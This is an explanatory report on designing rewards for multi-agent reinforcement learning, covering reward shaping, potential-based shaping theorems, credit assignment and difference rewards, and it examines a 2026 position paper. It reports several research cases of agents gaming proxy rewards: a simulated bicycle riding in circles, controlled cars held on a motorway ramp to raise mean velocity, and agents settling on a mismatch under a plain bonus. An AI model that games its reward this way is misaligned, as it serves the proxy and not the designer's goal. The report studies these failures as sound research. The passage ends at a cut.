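# Why hand-designed rewards struggle in multi-agent reinforcement learning: credit assignment, non-stationarity and the growth of joint actions

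## Rewards for teams of learning agents, and the claim that designing them by hand cannot scale

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent, the program that makes the choices, acts in an environment, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to increase its total reward. Multi-agent reinforcement learning (MARL) trains several agents at once in a shared environment, where each agent's results depend on what the others do. Researchers have applied it to warehouse robots, traffic, electronic markets and video games. In every case, somebody has to decide what to reward each agent for. Choosing and tuning these rewards by hand is usually called reward engineering.

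Designing rewards by hand is fiddly. In the textbook *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Albrecht, Christianos and Schäfer (2024) sketch a reward for self-driving cars that combines a large penalty for collisions, a positive reward for short driving times, and penalties for abrupt braking and frequent lane changes. The designer must then decide how many lane changes a saved minute is worth, and the answer has to keep working while the other cars are learning too. In *The End of Reward Engineering*, Su, Sun and Yu (2026) argue that this approach cannot scale to teams of agents and that objectives in plain language should replace it. Their argument relies on a few technical terms, which the example of a small kitchen can explain.

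### Two cooks, paid per dish

Carroll, Shah and colleagues (2019) built a simplified version of the video game Overcooked for *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*. Two cooks share a kitchen laid out on a grid. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps for the soup to cook, pour it into a dish and carry it to a serving counter. Each delivery gives both cooks 20 points, and nothing else in the game earns points.

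The *state* is everything about the kitchen that affects what happens next: where each cook stands and faces, what each one holds, how many onions are in the pot, and how long the soup has been cooking. At every time step, each cook takes one of six *actions*: moving up, down, left or right, staying put, or interacting with whatever is in front of them. A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state, and training changes only this rule.

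The *return* is the sum of rewards from some moment onward, with later rewards counting for less. Given a *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1, it is r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …, and the learner looks for a policy that makes the expected value of this sum as large as possible. Carroll and colleagues set γ to 0.99. A soup delivered at step 60 is then worth 20 × 0.99⁶⁰, or about 10.9 points, from the standpoint of the start, and a second soup at step 100 adds about 7.3. If the cooks made both deliveries 20 steps sooner, their return would rise from 18.3 to 22.3. (Another way to read γ = 0.99 is that the shift has a 1% chance of ending after every step.)

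The formal model behind all this is the *Markov game*, also known as a stochastic game, which goes back to Lloyd Shapley in 1953. It consists of:

- a set of agents, numbered 1 to n;
- a set of states, with a probability for each state of being the starting one;
- a set of actions Aᵢ for each agent i, so that one choice from every agent makes up a *joint action* a = (a₁, …, aₙ);
- a transition rule T(s′ | s, a), the probability that state s′ follows when the agents take joint action a in state s;
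- a reward function Rᵢ(s, a, s′) for each agent i.

"Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and joint action. With one agent, the definition reduces to the Markov decision process, the standard model of ordinary reinforcement learning. With several agents, the transition rule and the rewards both depend on the joint action. Two cooks with six actions each have 36 joint actions in every state. Each cook's return depends on both policies, so a cook who handles onions perfectly earns nothing if their partner blocks the serving counter.

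The definition allows the agents' rewards to differ, as in chess, where they are opposed, or traffic, where they partly agree. The kitchen is the cooperative case, in which all agents share the same reward, R₁ = R₂ = … = Rₙ. *An Initial Introduction to Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Amato, 2024) defines cooperative MARL by this shared reward. In its formal model, each agent may also see only part of the state, like a cook in a kitchen divided by a wall.

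Twenty points per soup is an accurate reward, but it arrives rarely. Untrained cooks move more or less at random, and a random pair has to fill the pot, fetch a dish, collect the soup and reach the counter before the reward differs from zero even once. Designers often deal with this by *reward shaping*:

r′ = r + F

Here r is the task reward, F is an extra reward for intermediate progress, and r′ is what the learner receives. Carroll and colleagues used an F that paid for placing an onion in the pot, for picking up a dish while a soup was cooking, and for picking up a soup with a dish. They then faded F to zero in a straight line, over the first 2.5 million time steps in most of their kitchens when the cooks trained only with copies of themselves, so that by the end only deliveries counted. (One restricted form of F, potential-based shaping, leaves the optimal policies unchanged without any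 fading.)

With more than one agent, F needs an index to show which agent receives the bonus. The bonus for placing an onion, for example, could go to the cook who placed it or to both cooks. If it goes only to the cook who placed it, the cooks are no longer training in a shared-reward game, even though soup is still the restaurant's only goal.

### The objective, the training reward and the learner

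People often use "the reward" for different things that are worth distinguishing. In the kitchen experiments, the *objective* was teamwork that serves soup, which Carroll and colleagues measured by the undiscounted points a pair collected in 400 time steps. The *training reward* was those points plus the fading bonuses. The *learner* was proximal policy optimisation (PPO), an algorithm that works in small steps to make actions more likely when their results are better than expected.

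The training reward can differ from the designer's objective. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), the agent optimises a proxy for the designer's preferences because the real preferences are too complex to write down exactly. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) treated a hand-written reward only as evidence of what its designer wants. Designers write rewards with certain training situations in mind, and the same reward can lead to undesirable behaviour in a new situation. The designer may also see more than the agent does, a case that *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) covers explicitly.

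What an agent learns from a training reward also depends on the learning algorithm. *Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) treats reward design as a search in which the algorithm trains an agent on each candidate reward, a separate fitness function scores the agent, and the best reward is the one whose agent scores highest. By that definition, a reward is good only for a given learner, so changing the algorithm may change the ranking of rewards even if the objective stays the same.

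This matters in practice because both gaps can produce the same symptom, too little soup. Carroll and colleagues trained an agent beside a fixed, fairly competent model of a human cook. In most layouts the agent never became a good cook and left the human model to collect the reward alone, even though the reward per soup was accurate and the shaping bonuses were in place. The problem did not arise in the one layout where neither cook can serve a dish alone. Changing the training schedule helped, so that the agent first practised with copies of itself and was then gradually paired with the human model. Someone who saw only the idle cook could easily have adjusted the onion bonus instead.

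Two kinds of learner come up often in this field. *Independent learners* each run an ordinary single-agent algorithm on their own observations, actions and rewards, and treat the other agents as part of the environment. A cook that learns this way compares only six actions in each state, but those actions seem to have different effects whenever the other cook learns something.

In *centralised training with decentralised execution*, which Amato describes as the most common arrangement, the training procedure can use all agents' information. For instance, it can judge one cook's move using both cooks' observations and actions. The trained policies take only local observations as input, so each cook can later work without a central controller.

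### The argument against reward engineering

Set out in steps, the case that Su and colleagues make runs roughly as follows.

1. Teams of learning agents need rewards that bring about the behaviour the designer wants, and at present people write and tune those rewards by hand.
2. When a team succeeds or fails, it is unclear which agent's actions were responsible, so the designer does not know whom to reward for what. This is the credit assignment problem.
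3. Each agent's effective environment changes as the other agents learn, so a reward that suits one stage of training may not suit the next. This is non-stationarity.
4. The possible interactions multiply combinatorially as agents join, and the work of providing for them outgrows the designer.
5. Large language models can turn a plain description of a goal into working reward code, and can revise the code as training goes on.
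6. Therefore natural-language objectives should replace hand-designed numerical rewards in multi-agent systems.

Su and colleagues state their conclusion more firmly in some places than in others. They announce an end to reward engineering in the title, but in the abstract they write that recent advances "point toward a shift", and in the closing section that the three difficulties "suggest" that reward engineering "cannot scale". In the near term, they expect language to supplement the older methods, with people refining rewards that a model has drafted. The paper has only one version, dated 13 January 2026, so these hedges were there from the start. The strong reading, that hand-designed rewards cannot scale, is more interesting than the mild and not very controversial one that language models are useful for drafting rewards.

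It is a position paper, and its main evidence comes from outside multi-agent learning. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes and improves reward code, and CARD, which revises such code using feedback from training, both worked with single agents. The paper also cites reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards, a method for training language models on problems with checkable answers, such as mathematics. A verifiable reward is typically a short program that gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, so it is still a numerical reward designed by a person, and a sparse one, much like 20 points per soup. The method's success suggests that designers can sometimes do without shaping, but it gives little support to the claim that language should replace numbers.

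The paper also joins two different proposals under one heading. In the first, a person describes the goal, a language model writes the reward function, and a standard algorithm trains the agents with it. The cooks still learn from r′ = r + F, but a model has written F. In the second, the agents themselves coordinate in language. They describe their abilities and intentions, a coordinating model proposes who does what, and they negotiate the rest in dialogue. Su and colleagues point to MetaGPT and AutoGen, two frameworks for teams of language-model agents, as early versions. Further in the future, they imagine agents that understand one another's goals without exchanging messages, which they call speculative. Evidence for one proposal does not carry over to the other. A model's ability to write good reward code for a robot hand is little evidence that two agents in conversation will divide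 up the work in a kitchen sensibly.

Su and colleagues do say what would test their view. They propose five experiments and give an expected outcome for each, but they ran none of them:

1. *Reward quality.* Compare expert-written rewards with model-written ones (with and without rounds of refinement) and with other automated methods, on robot control, traffic junctions and resource sharing, with ten training runs per condition.
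2. *Transfer.* Keep one prompt fixed while the number of agents, the obstacles and the goals vary, and then carry a single prompt across warehouses, robot patrols, sensor networks and traffic.
3. *Adaptation.* Add two agents to a team of four partway through training, or switch the goal from speed to mostly safety, or alter the physics, and time how long the team takes to recover 90% of its earlier performance.
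4. *Scale.* Grow the team from 2 agents to 50 under three different learning algorithms, and record both how well the agents learn and how much design work each kind of reward takes.
5. *Legibility.* Ask 60 participants to predict, diagnose and correct agents' behaviour, working either from about 20 lines of reward code or from about two sentences of English.

For the scaling experiment, the researchers predict that writing a language objective will take the same effort however many agents there are, while the effort of hand-crafting rewards will grow at least in proportion to the number of agents. They also predict that learning will scale about equally well under either kind of reward. If both predictions hold, a language objective would save the designer work but would not make learning easier for large teams.

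In their textbook, Albrecht and colleagues discuss non-stationarity, credit assignment and scaling as challenges for learning algorithms in games whose rewards are already fixed. Amato notes that finding the best policies for a cooperative team with partial views is, in the worst case, essentially doubly exponential in difficulty, whereas the problem for a single agent with a full view is polynomial in its size. That result takes the reward function as given, so the difficulty would remain even if the reward were flawless, whoever or whatever designed it.

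The three difficulties support the conclusion only if they hurt hand-written rewards in some way that they do not hurt machine-written ones. The prediction about design effort is the best candidate for such a difference, but the kitchen example gives some reason to doubt it. The three bonuses that Carroll and colleagues wrote attach to events, such as an onion going into a pot, so adding a third cook would require no new code, though the sizes of the bonuses might need retuning. The proposed scaling experiment would show how much retuning matters, because it includes a hand-written reward with a fixed structure and no retuning.

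## What shaping can guarantee when several agents learn

Designers add a shaping bonus to help an agent reach the task reward, but if the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly, it may earn more by never finishing the task. Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, rewarded an agent on a simulated bicycle for driving towards a goal and did not punish it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around its starting point.

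A bonus much smaller than the reward for the real goal can still change the best policy. In the main example of *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), the agent maximises its average reward per step. Reaching the real goal gives a large reward M, but the agent then spends a very long time in an ordinary state. Staying at an intermediate goal gives M/20 at every step, which is a higher average, so the best policy is to stay there.

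### A proxy on the motorway, and experts in a grid world

*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) simulates cars on a ramp trying to merge into motorway traffic. Most cars follow a fixed model of a human driver. A learned policy sets the acceleration of the others, based on each one's position and speed and those of the cars just ahead and behind. The objective was short commutes without much acceleration. For training, the researchers replaced commute time with the mean velocity of the vehicles, a plausible substitute because faster traffic usually means shorter trips.

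Policies with small neural networks learned to merge, slowing the other cars slightly. Those with larger networks kept the controlled cars stopped on the ramp, which can raise the mean velocity and so the reward. As a made-up example, suppose 19 cars are on the motorway and one is on the ramp. If merging slows every car to 27 metres per second, the mean is 27. If the ramp car never moves, the other 19 can travel at 30 and the mean is 28.5, but the ramp car's passengers never arrive and the average commute gets much longer.

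Pan and colleagues tried nine such proxies in four environments. Five led to a fall in the true reward, and in four of those the behaviour changed abruptly once the network passed a certain size. The motorway example fits this report's topic imperfectly, because a single policy drives all the learning cars and the human drivers never learn. It also differs from shaping, because mean velocity replaces part of the task reward, whereas a shaping bonus is added to it. But it clearly shows a team average rising because one member has stopped taking part.

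Most designers rely on testing to catch mistakes like this. *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (Booth, Knox and colleagues, 2023) reports a survey of 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom said they had designed their latest reward by trial and error. The researchers then watched 30 people with training in the field, more than half of them PhD students, spend an hour each on Hungry Thirsty, a small grid world with food in one corner and water in another. The agent can eat only when it is not thirsty, and at each step it becomes thirsty with probability 0.1. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it is not hungry. Participants chose an algorithm, its settings and four reward values, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

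Of the participants, 53% submitted a reward whose best policy was wrong for at least some placements of the food and water, usually because they rated how good each state was without adding up what the agent would collect over time. One participant gave 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty and −0.35 for being fed but thirsty. With those rewards, the best policy is to stand at the water and drink forever. Nearly all participants (97%) shaped the reward, although all the available algorithms could learn from the plain score.

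Booth and colleagues also looked for overfitting, where a reward suits one learner but fails with another. They used three standard algorithms to retrain agents on every reward each participant had tried. Of the 22 participants whose results they could assess, 15 (68%) had discarded a reward that did clearly better than their final choice with at least one of these algorithms. This test makes overfitting rather easy to find, because it ignores which algorithm the participant was using.

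Their computer experiments are stronger evidence. The researchers ranked 5,196 reward functions by the scores they led to, then changed only the discount factor, from 0.99 to 0.8, and ranked them again. The two rankings were almost uncorrelated (a rank correlation of 0.07, where 1 would mean identical order). The experiments used one agent on a grid of at most 36 squares, so hand-written rewards can go badly wrong even without teammates.

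### Bonuses that the agent has to pay back

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found a form of bonus that cannot become the goal. The designer gives every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, which is higher for more promising states. A move from s to s′ then earns

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor that the learner itself uses. For the bicycle, the potential could be minus the distance to the goal. Riding closer would pay, riding away would cost, and a full circle would earn nothing (leaving discounting aside).

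The proof is short. Take a run through the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and s₃, and add up the discounted bonuses:

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] = γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀).

The sum telescopes because each intermediate potential appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. After N steps, only γᴺΦ(s_N) − Φ(s₀) is left. If the run never ends, γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded, the first term goes to zero and the bonuses total −Φ(s₀). The agent's choices do not affect where it starts, so shaping shifts the return of every policy by the same amount and does not change which policy is best.

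In the Overcooked kitchen, suppose the potential is 3 points for each onion in the pot, and γ is 0.99. The first onion earns 0.99 × 3 = 2.97 points, the second 0.99 × 6 − 3 = 2.94, and the third 2.91. While the full pot cooks, the cooks lose 0.09 points per time step. When a cook takes the soup out, the potential falls from 9 to 0, and they lose 9 points. The onion bonuses in effect give the cooks part of the delivery reward early. Carroll and colleagues used bonuses that were not subtracted later, so they relied on phasing them out.

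*Reward Shaping in Episodic Reinforcement Learning* (Grześ, 2017) works out the extra condition that shaping needs when runs end. If a run stops after N steps, the term γᴺΦ(s_N) does not vanish, and the agent can influence it by choosing where to finish. In the paper's example, an agent chooses between two final states. The first has a reward of 0 and a potential of 1,000, and the second has a reward of 100 and a potential of 10. Starting from a state with potential 0, the agent gets 1,000γ from the first and 100 + 10γ from the second, so it prefers the state with no reward for any γ above 10/99.

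The remedy is to set the potential to zero at the end of every run, even one that ends only because time is up. Cooks who have three onions in the pot when time runs out then lose their 9 points. Otherwise, they could gain points by filling a pot that nobody will serve.

Small departures from the potential-based form can undo the guarantee. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues, 2024) describes a published method for turning any ordinary bonus into a potential-based one. Other researchers later proved that the method protects only the first action of a run, and that later actions may no longer be the best ones for the original task. Forbes and colleagues offer a replacement with its own proof and tested it on two single-agent tasks.

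### The theorem for several agents

With several agents, there may be no single best policy to preserve, because each agent's best policy depends on the others' policies. Theorists therefore ask whether shaping preserves the *Nash equilibria*, which are sets of policies, one for each agent, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

Devlin and Kudenko (2011), in *Theoretical Considerations of Potential-Based Reward Shaping for Multi-Agent Systems*, proved that potential-based shaping preserves a game's equilibria. The proof again uses the telescoping sum. If the policies of all agents but one are fixed, shaping subtracts the same Φ(s₀) from the return of every policy the remaining agent could choose, so its best replies stay the same. This holds for every agent, so the shaped and original games have exactly the same equilibria, however many of the agents receive shaping.

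Lu, Schwartz and Givigi (2011), in *Policy Invariance under Reward Transformations for General-Sum Stochastic Games*, independently proved the same result, with a separate potential for each agent. They also proved a converse, that if a shaping reward is not potential-based, there may be a game in which an equilibrium of the shaped version is not an equilibrium of the original. That game need not be the designer's, so a plain onion bonus may do no harm in a particular kitchen, but the theorem does not guarantee this.

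If each cook has a separate potential, the designer can give an onion bonus to one cook or to both. Neither choice changes the equilibria, as long as the bonus is potential-based. But a potential depends on the state, so the state must record who placed the onion for the bonus to go only to that cook.

The potentials can even change during training. Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, replaced the formula with

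F = γΦ(s′, t′) − Φ(s, t),

where t and t′ are the times at which the agent arrived in s and s′. Whatever value the agent was credited with on entering a state, it gives back the same value on leaving, so the sum still telescopes. The researchers tested this with potentials drawn at random on every visit, which never settle down. A single agent in a maze still learned the shortest route of 41 steps, though more slowly than without shaping. Pairs of agents in a coordination game still settled only on equilibria of the original game.

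Su and colleagues propose that a language model revise the reward code during training. These revisions cannot change the task's equilibria if they alter only Φ and each shaping reward subtracts the value Φ had when the agent entered the state it is leaving. The same holds when a person retunes Φ by hand.

All of these results are about the game, and a learning algorithm may not reach any of its equilibria. In *SAT-MARL*, Ritz, Phan and colleagues (2020) trained up to eight agents in a simulated factory. They computed the shaping with γ = 1, but most of their learners used 0.95, and the mismatch strictly voids the guarantee. They judged the practical effect negligible in their factory and pointed out that deep neural networks have no proof of optimality anyway.

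### Same equilibria, different outcomes

A game can have good and bad equilibria, and the theorem doesn't determine which one the agents will reach. Devlin and Kudenko's 2011 experiment shows how much this can matter. Two agents start together, and the first agent chooses between a safe route, which gives a reward of 9, and a risky one. On the risky route, each agent picks one of two actions, and they get 10 if their actions match and lose 10 if they don't. The safe route is an equilibrium, and so is matching on either action. A mismatch is not, because the first agent would do better by taking the safe route.

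The researchers trained pairs of independent learners with four different rewards, repeating each experiment 100 times.

| Shaping | Extra reward | Result |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | Pairs match 72% of the time |
| Helpful potential | Potentials of 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route, 15 at a match | Pairs match 100% of the time |
| Misleading potential | Potentials of 5 at the start, 10 on the risky route, 15 at a mismatch | Pairs never match and take the safe route |
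| Plain bonus | 5, 10 and 30 for entering the start, the risky route and a mismatch | Pairs learn to mismatch |

The plain bonus did what the converse theorem warns of. A mismatch now pays −10 + 30 = 20, twice as much as a match, so the agents settled on the one result that loses points in the real task. The misleading potential could not do that. It did steer every pair away from the best equilibrium, and it did so quickly. Those pairs settled after about 10,000 episodes, while unshaped pairs needed 29,000. Anyone judging the shaping by how fast training converged would have thought it a success. (The damage was small here, but only because the safe route pays 9. If it paid 1, the misleading potential would cost the team nearly everything.)

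Shaping has this power because of how these agents learn. They used Q-learning, in which each agent keeps a table estimating the return it can expect from each action in each state. Devlin and Kudenko proved that an agent shaped with a fixed potential behaves the same as an unshaped agent that starts with Φ(s) added to its estimates for each state s. The potential therefore acts as an initial belief about which states are good. A single agent that keeps exploring will eventually correct a false belief and lose only time. With two agents, the false belief affects what each one tries early on, and so what the other learns from. By the time the estimates are accurate, the agents may have adapted to each other so that neither can gain by changing alone.

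Even random shaping can change what agents learn, sometimes for the better. In their 2012 experiment, Devlin and Kudenko lowered the safe payoff to 5. Without shaping, fewer than 10% of pairs learned to match. Pairs with random potentials matched more often, even when the potentials were biased towards a mismatch. The potentials contained no useful advice, so the improvement must have come from the different exploration they caused. A better result with shaping is therefore weak evidence that the designer's advice was useful.

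### Where a good potential comes from

For a single agent, Ng, Harada and Russell suggested using the best achievable return from each state as its potential. Those values would guide learning very well, but knowing them means having already solved the task. With several agents, the values also depend on which equilibrium the designer has in mind.

In practice, people design potentials using rules of thumb. *An Empirical Study of Potential-Based Reward Shaping and Advice* (Devlin, Grześ and Kudenko, 2011) describes potentials for KeepAway, a simulated football exercise, that encouraged players to keep a minimum distance from teammates or to take on particular roles. *Plan-based reward shaping for multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Devlin and Kudenko) acknowledges that the theory had justified potential-based shaping without explaining how to generate a useful potential, and builds potentials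 from planning knowledge.

*Vision-Based Generic Potential Function for Policy Alignment in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) computes the potential with a model trained on pictures and captions. Each state of a football match is drawn as an image, and the potential is the image's similarity to a sentence such as "the home players show cooperative attacking tactics". Teams trained with this potential won more often than teams trained without it. If the model misjudges a position, the wrong score can mislead the players' exploration, but because the shaping is potential-based, it cannot create a new equilibrium in which players merely look cooperative.

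### When the game lasts one step

Some games leave a potential nothing to work with. Suppose two cooks must each choose the left or the right pot at the same moment. They earn 10 points if they choose the same pot and lose 10 if they don't, and then the game is over. Lu and colleagues call a game with several players and a single state a matrix game. All four joint actions lead from the same start state s₀ to the same end, where the potential is zero. For every one of them,

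F = γ × 0 − Φ(s₀) = −Φ(s₀).

If Φ(s₀) is 4, the payoffs of 10 and −10 become 6 and −14. The gap between them is still 20, so the shaping does not help the cooks choose a pot. Giving each cook a separate potential would only subtract a different constant from each cook's payoffs. Treating "both left" and "one each" as different end states would not help either, because Grześ's condition sets the potential of every end state to zero.

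The last move of a longer game has the same problem. Any joint action that ends the run from state s earns a shaping reward of −Φ(s), however good or bad it was. The helpful potential in the coordination game could favour a match only because the agents had one more move afterwards, when the shaping term subtracted the bonus.

Shaping can also use a potential that depends on the action as well as the state, which would let the designer favour the left pot outright. Forbes and colleagues explain that the guarantee then holds only if the learner adds the potential back to its estimates. The designer also has to know in advance which action deserves the higher potential. For the two cooks that is easy, since any fixed convention will do. In a larger team, where the designer sees a good or bad result but cannot tell whose action caused it, the reward has to compare what each agent did with what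 it might have done instead. Difference rewards make this comparison, and researchers have also combined them with potentials.

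## Credit assignment: who earned the team's reward

Suppose a soup reaches the counter at step 60 and both cooks receive 20 points. *Temporal* credit assignment means working out which of the 60 steps contributed to the reward, such as the step when the third onion went into the pot. *Structural* credit assignment means working out how much each cook contributed. A single agent on a long task faces only the temporal problem, and a team whose game ends after one joint action faces only the structural one, but most team tasks involve both. Shaping mainly eases the temporal problem, because it rewards agents sooner.

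### A hundred teammates as noise

Suppose that n agents each choose 0 or 1 at random, and every agent receives the sum of the choices as its reward. An agent that switches from 0 to 1 raises the reward by 1, but the other n − 1 choices add noise. Each choice has a variance of 1/4, so the noise has a standard deviation of √(n−1)/2. This is half the size of the agent's own effect when there are two agents, and five times its size when there are 101.

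An agent that knows only its own choices and the team's reward can compare its average reward after choosing 1 with its average after choosing 0. If it tries each action in half of m trials, the difference between the averages has a standard error of √((n−1)/m). For the true difference of 1 to be twice the standard error, the agent needs m = 4(n−1) trials. That makes 400 trials for a team of 101 and 4,000 for a team of 1,001. (All the agents can learn from the same trials. Even so, about 2% of them would end up preferring the wrong action by bad luck.)

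A central learner that sees every agent's choice can do better by having all the agents choose 0, then switching them to 1 one at a time and measuring how each switch changes the team's reward. This takes n + 1 trials for n agents, so the number of trials still grows linearly with the size of the team.

Bagnell and Ng (2005), in *On Local Rewards and Scaling Distributed Reinforcement Learning*, proved that no learner can avoid this growth entirely if it sees only the team's reward. Their game is nearly the same. Each agent has two actions, one worth 1 and the other worth 0, and the learner doesn't know which is which. After each trial it sees only the team's average. For any such learner there is a version of the game in which getting within 0.05 of the best average takes at least

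m ≥ (0.32n − 1.39) / ln(n + 1)

trials. The proof counts possibilities. The average can take only n + 1 values, so m trials can produce at most (n + 1)ᵐ different records, and the learner's final policy depends on the record. But there are 2ⁿ versions of the game, and any one policy does well in only a tiny fraction of them. If m is too small, the learner has too few possible answers to cover all the versions.

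The bound is loose for small teams, and for 101 agents it requires only 7 trials. Bagnell and Ng give the example of a city with 100,000 traffic lights and one trial per day, where they say learning may take on the order of 100,000 days. The bound itself guarantees only a minimum of about 2,800 days, which is still more than seven years.

If each agent's own reward is visible, the number of trials needs to grow only with the logarithm of n. Each extra trial cuts the chance that a particular agent is misled by a roughly constant factor, so doubling the team adds only a fixed number of trials. Bagnell and Ng need several assumptions for this result:

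- The team's reward is the average of local rewards, and each local reward depends only on one agent's state and action.
- Each agent's next state depends on a limited number of neighbours, and the learner knows who they are.
- While collecting data, the agents visit every local situation often enough.

The learner then builds a model from the local data and solves it offline, which may take a lot of computation. In a simulated network of computers that crash more often when their neighbours do, a learner using the global reward needed a number of samples that grew roughly linearly with the size of the network. A learner using local rewards needed about the same number at every size tried, up to more than 100 machines, but it wasn't guaranteed to find the best policy for the whole network.

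The lower bound applies to every reward that gives the whole team a single number, whether a person or a language model wrote it. A designer who writes a separate reward for each agent supplies the information that a single number lacks, so this part of the theory supports more detailed reward design. But separate rewards can put teammates in conflict. Zohar, Mannor and Tennenholtz (2022), in *Locality Matters*, compare the problem to coaching a large football team. Criticising the player who lost the ball teaches more than criticising everyone, but agents trained naively on their own rewards may become greedy and stop cooperating.

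### Paying for the difference an agent made

David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer developed a reward that is specific to each agent but still serves the team. The *difference reward* for agent i is

Dᵢ = G(a) − G(a₋ᵢ, cᵢ).

Here G is the team's reward, a is the joint action, a₋ᵢ is the other agents' actions, and cᵢ is a default action for agent i, such as standing still. *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* calls this idea "wonderful life utility", after the film in which a man sees what his town would have been like without him.

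Difference rewards are *aligned*, meaning that a change of action that raises the agent's own reward also raises the team's, because the agent's action doesn't affect the subtracted term. They also tend to have high *learnability*, a kind of signal-to-noise ratio that *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* defines as how strongly an agent's reward depends on its own action compared with everyone else's. A shared team reward is perfectly aligned but has poor learnability. A striker's personal goal count is easy to learn from, but it is misaligned whenever a pass would be better.

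In the example with 101 agents, if the default action is 0, the subtracted term is the sum of the other agents' choices, so Dᵢ = aᵢ. This removes the noise, so each agent needs to try each action only once, however large the team is. If the default is 1, the rewards for actions 1 and 0 are 0 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, but they still differ by 1. In most tasks some noise remains because the value of one agent's action depends on what the others do. For example, an onion is worth little if nobody brings a dish.

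To compute the method's modified reward, the designer must know what the team would have earned if the agent had acted differently. This takes little computation if G is a known formula. Otherwise, as Foerster, Farquhar and colleagues (2017) point out in *Counterfactual Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, each agent needs its own extra simulation, and a good default action can be hard to choose. With 101 agents, every trial needs 101 further evaluations of G. The work that grows linearly with the number of agents has then moved from the real world into the simulator, which is worthwhile only if simulation takes little computation. Castellini, Devlin and colleagues (2021), in *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients*, avoid the simulator by training a neural network to predict the reward and using its predictions to estimate the missing term.

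Games with many steps need more care. Suppose one cook fills the pot with onions and the other delivers the soup. If the designer applies the formula to each step's reward separately, the cook who delivers the soup gets 20 points, because the team would have earned nothing at that step if that cook had stood still. The cook who filled the pot gets zero, because by then their actions make no difference. Alignment also fails, because filling the pot made the delivery possible but earns no reward. A correct comparison has to include the later effects of each action. *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems* includes them with an "effect set" version of the reward, which holds everything the agent influences at a fixed value.

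Difference rewards can also be combined with potential-based shaping, as Devlin, Yliniemi and colleagues (2014) showed in *Potential-Based Difference Rewards for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*. They proposed two combinations, which both change the reward:

- *Counterfactual as potential* uses the subtracted term, the team's performance without the agent, as the potential. The designer needs no special knowledge of the task, and the Nash equilibria stay the same.
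- *Difference rewards incorporating potential-based shaping* starts from the difference reward and adds a potential that a person has designed.

Agents trained with the second combination learned up to 23.8 times faster than agents with difference rewards alone, or reached joint policies that were up to 196% better. Devlin and colleagues attribute these gains to prior knowledge of the task. Hand-written advice therefore still helped after the difference reward had dealt with much of the credit assignment problem.

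### Keeping the reward and changing the learner

Other methods leave the team's reward alone and change how each agent learns from it. One is counterfactual multi-agent policy gradients, or COMA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced. During training, a neural network called a *critic* estimates Q(s, a), the return to expect after joint action a in state s. COMA then scores agent i's action by its *advantage*:

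Aᵢ = Q(s, a) − Σ πᵢ(a′ᵢ) Q(s, (a₋ᵢ, a′ᵢ)).

The sum runs over every action the agent could have taken, each weighted by its probability under the agent's current policy πᵢ. In effect, COMA replaces the default action with the agent's average behaviour. In the example, an agent that picks 0 or 1 with equal probability gets an advantage of 0.5 for choosing 1 and −0.5 for choosing 0, whatever the other 100 agents do. Because Q includes future rewards, a good critic would also credit the cook who handled the onions.

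As Amato explains, the subtracted sum, or *baseline*, doesn't depend on the action the agent took, so it doesn't bias the direction of learning. COMA needs no simulator for the counterfactuals and no default action, but during training it needs every agent's actions, and the full state if available. In small StarCraft video game battles where each agent controlled one unit, COMA did better on average than other methods of the same family. Its best agents were competitive with central controllers that could see everything.

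Kuba, Wen and colleagues (2021), in *Settling the Variance of Multi-Agent Policy Gradients*, worked out how much noise such a baseline removes. A policy-gradient learner estimates from samples which way to adjust its policy, and the variance of that estimate determines how many samples it needs. The researchers compared a learner that scores joint actions with one that scores only the agent's own action, averaged over what the others might do. The extra variance is at most

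(n − 1) · (εB)² / (1 − γ²).

Here ε is the largest advantage any single action can have, B limits how strongly one sample can push the policy, and γ is the discount factor. The formula is an upper limit, so variance *can* grow linearly with the number of agents but doesn't have to. It does in the example, where ε is 0.5 and γ is 0 because the game lasts one step. With 101 agents, the limit is 100 × 0.25 × B² = 25B², and 25 is the square of the standard deviation of 5 found earlier.

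With COMA's baseline, the limit no longer contains n, but the agent's own exploration still causes noise. In one of Kuba and colleagues' examples, an agent chooses among actions worth 2, 1 and 100 with probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1. COMA's baseline is 11.7, close to the values of the ordinary actions, so the rare good action occasionally produces a huge score. Giving rare actions more weight in the baseline cuts the variance from 1,015 to 673. In the researchers' tests on StarCraft battles and simulated robot control, this improved baseline made training more stable and raised performance.

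These results assume that the critic is accurate. In practice, the critic has to learn the effect of each agent's actions from the team's reward, so Bagnell and Ng's lower bound still applies to COMA as a whole, as it does to the next two methods.

### Splitting the value, and the lazy agent

*Value decomposition* has the learner split its estimate of the team's return into one part per agent. Sunehag, Lever and colleagues (2017), in *Value-Decomposition Networks For Cooperative Multi-Agent Learning*, used a plain sum:

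Q(h, a) ≈ Q₁(h₁, a₁) + … + Qₙ(hₙ, aₙ).

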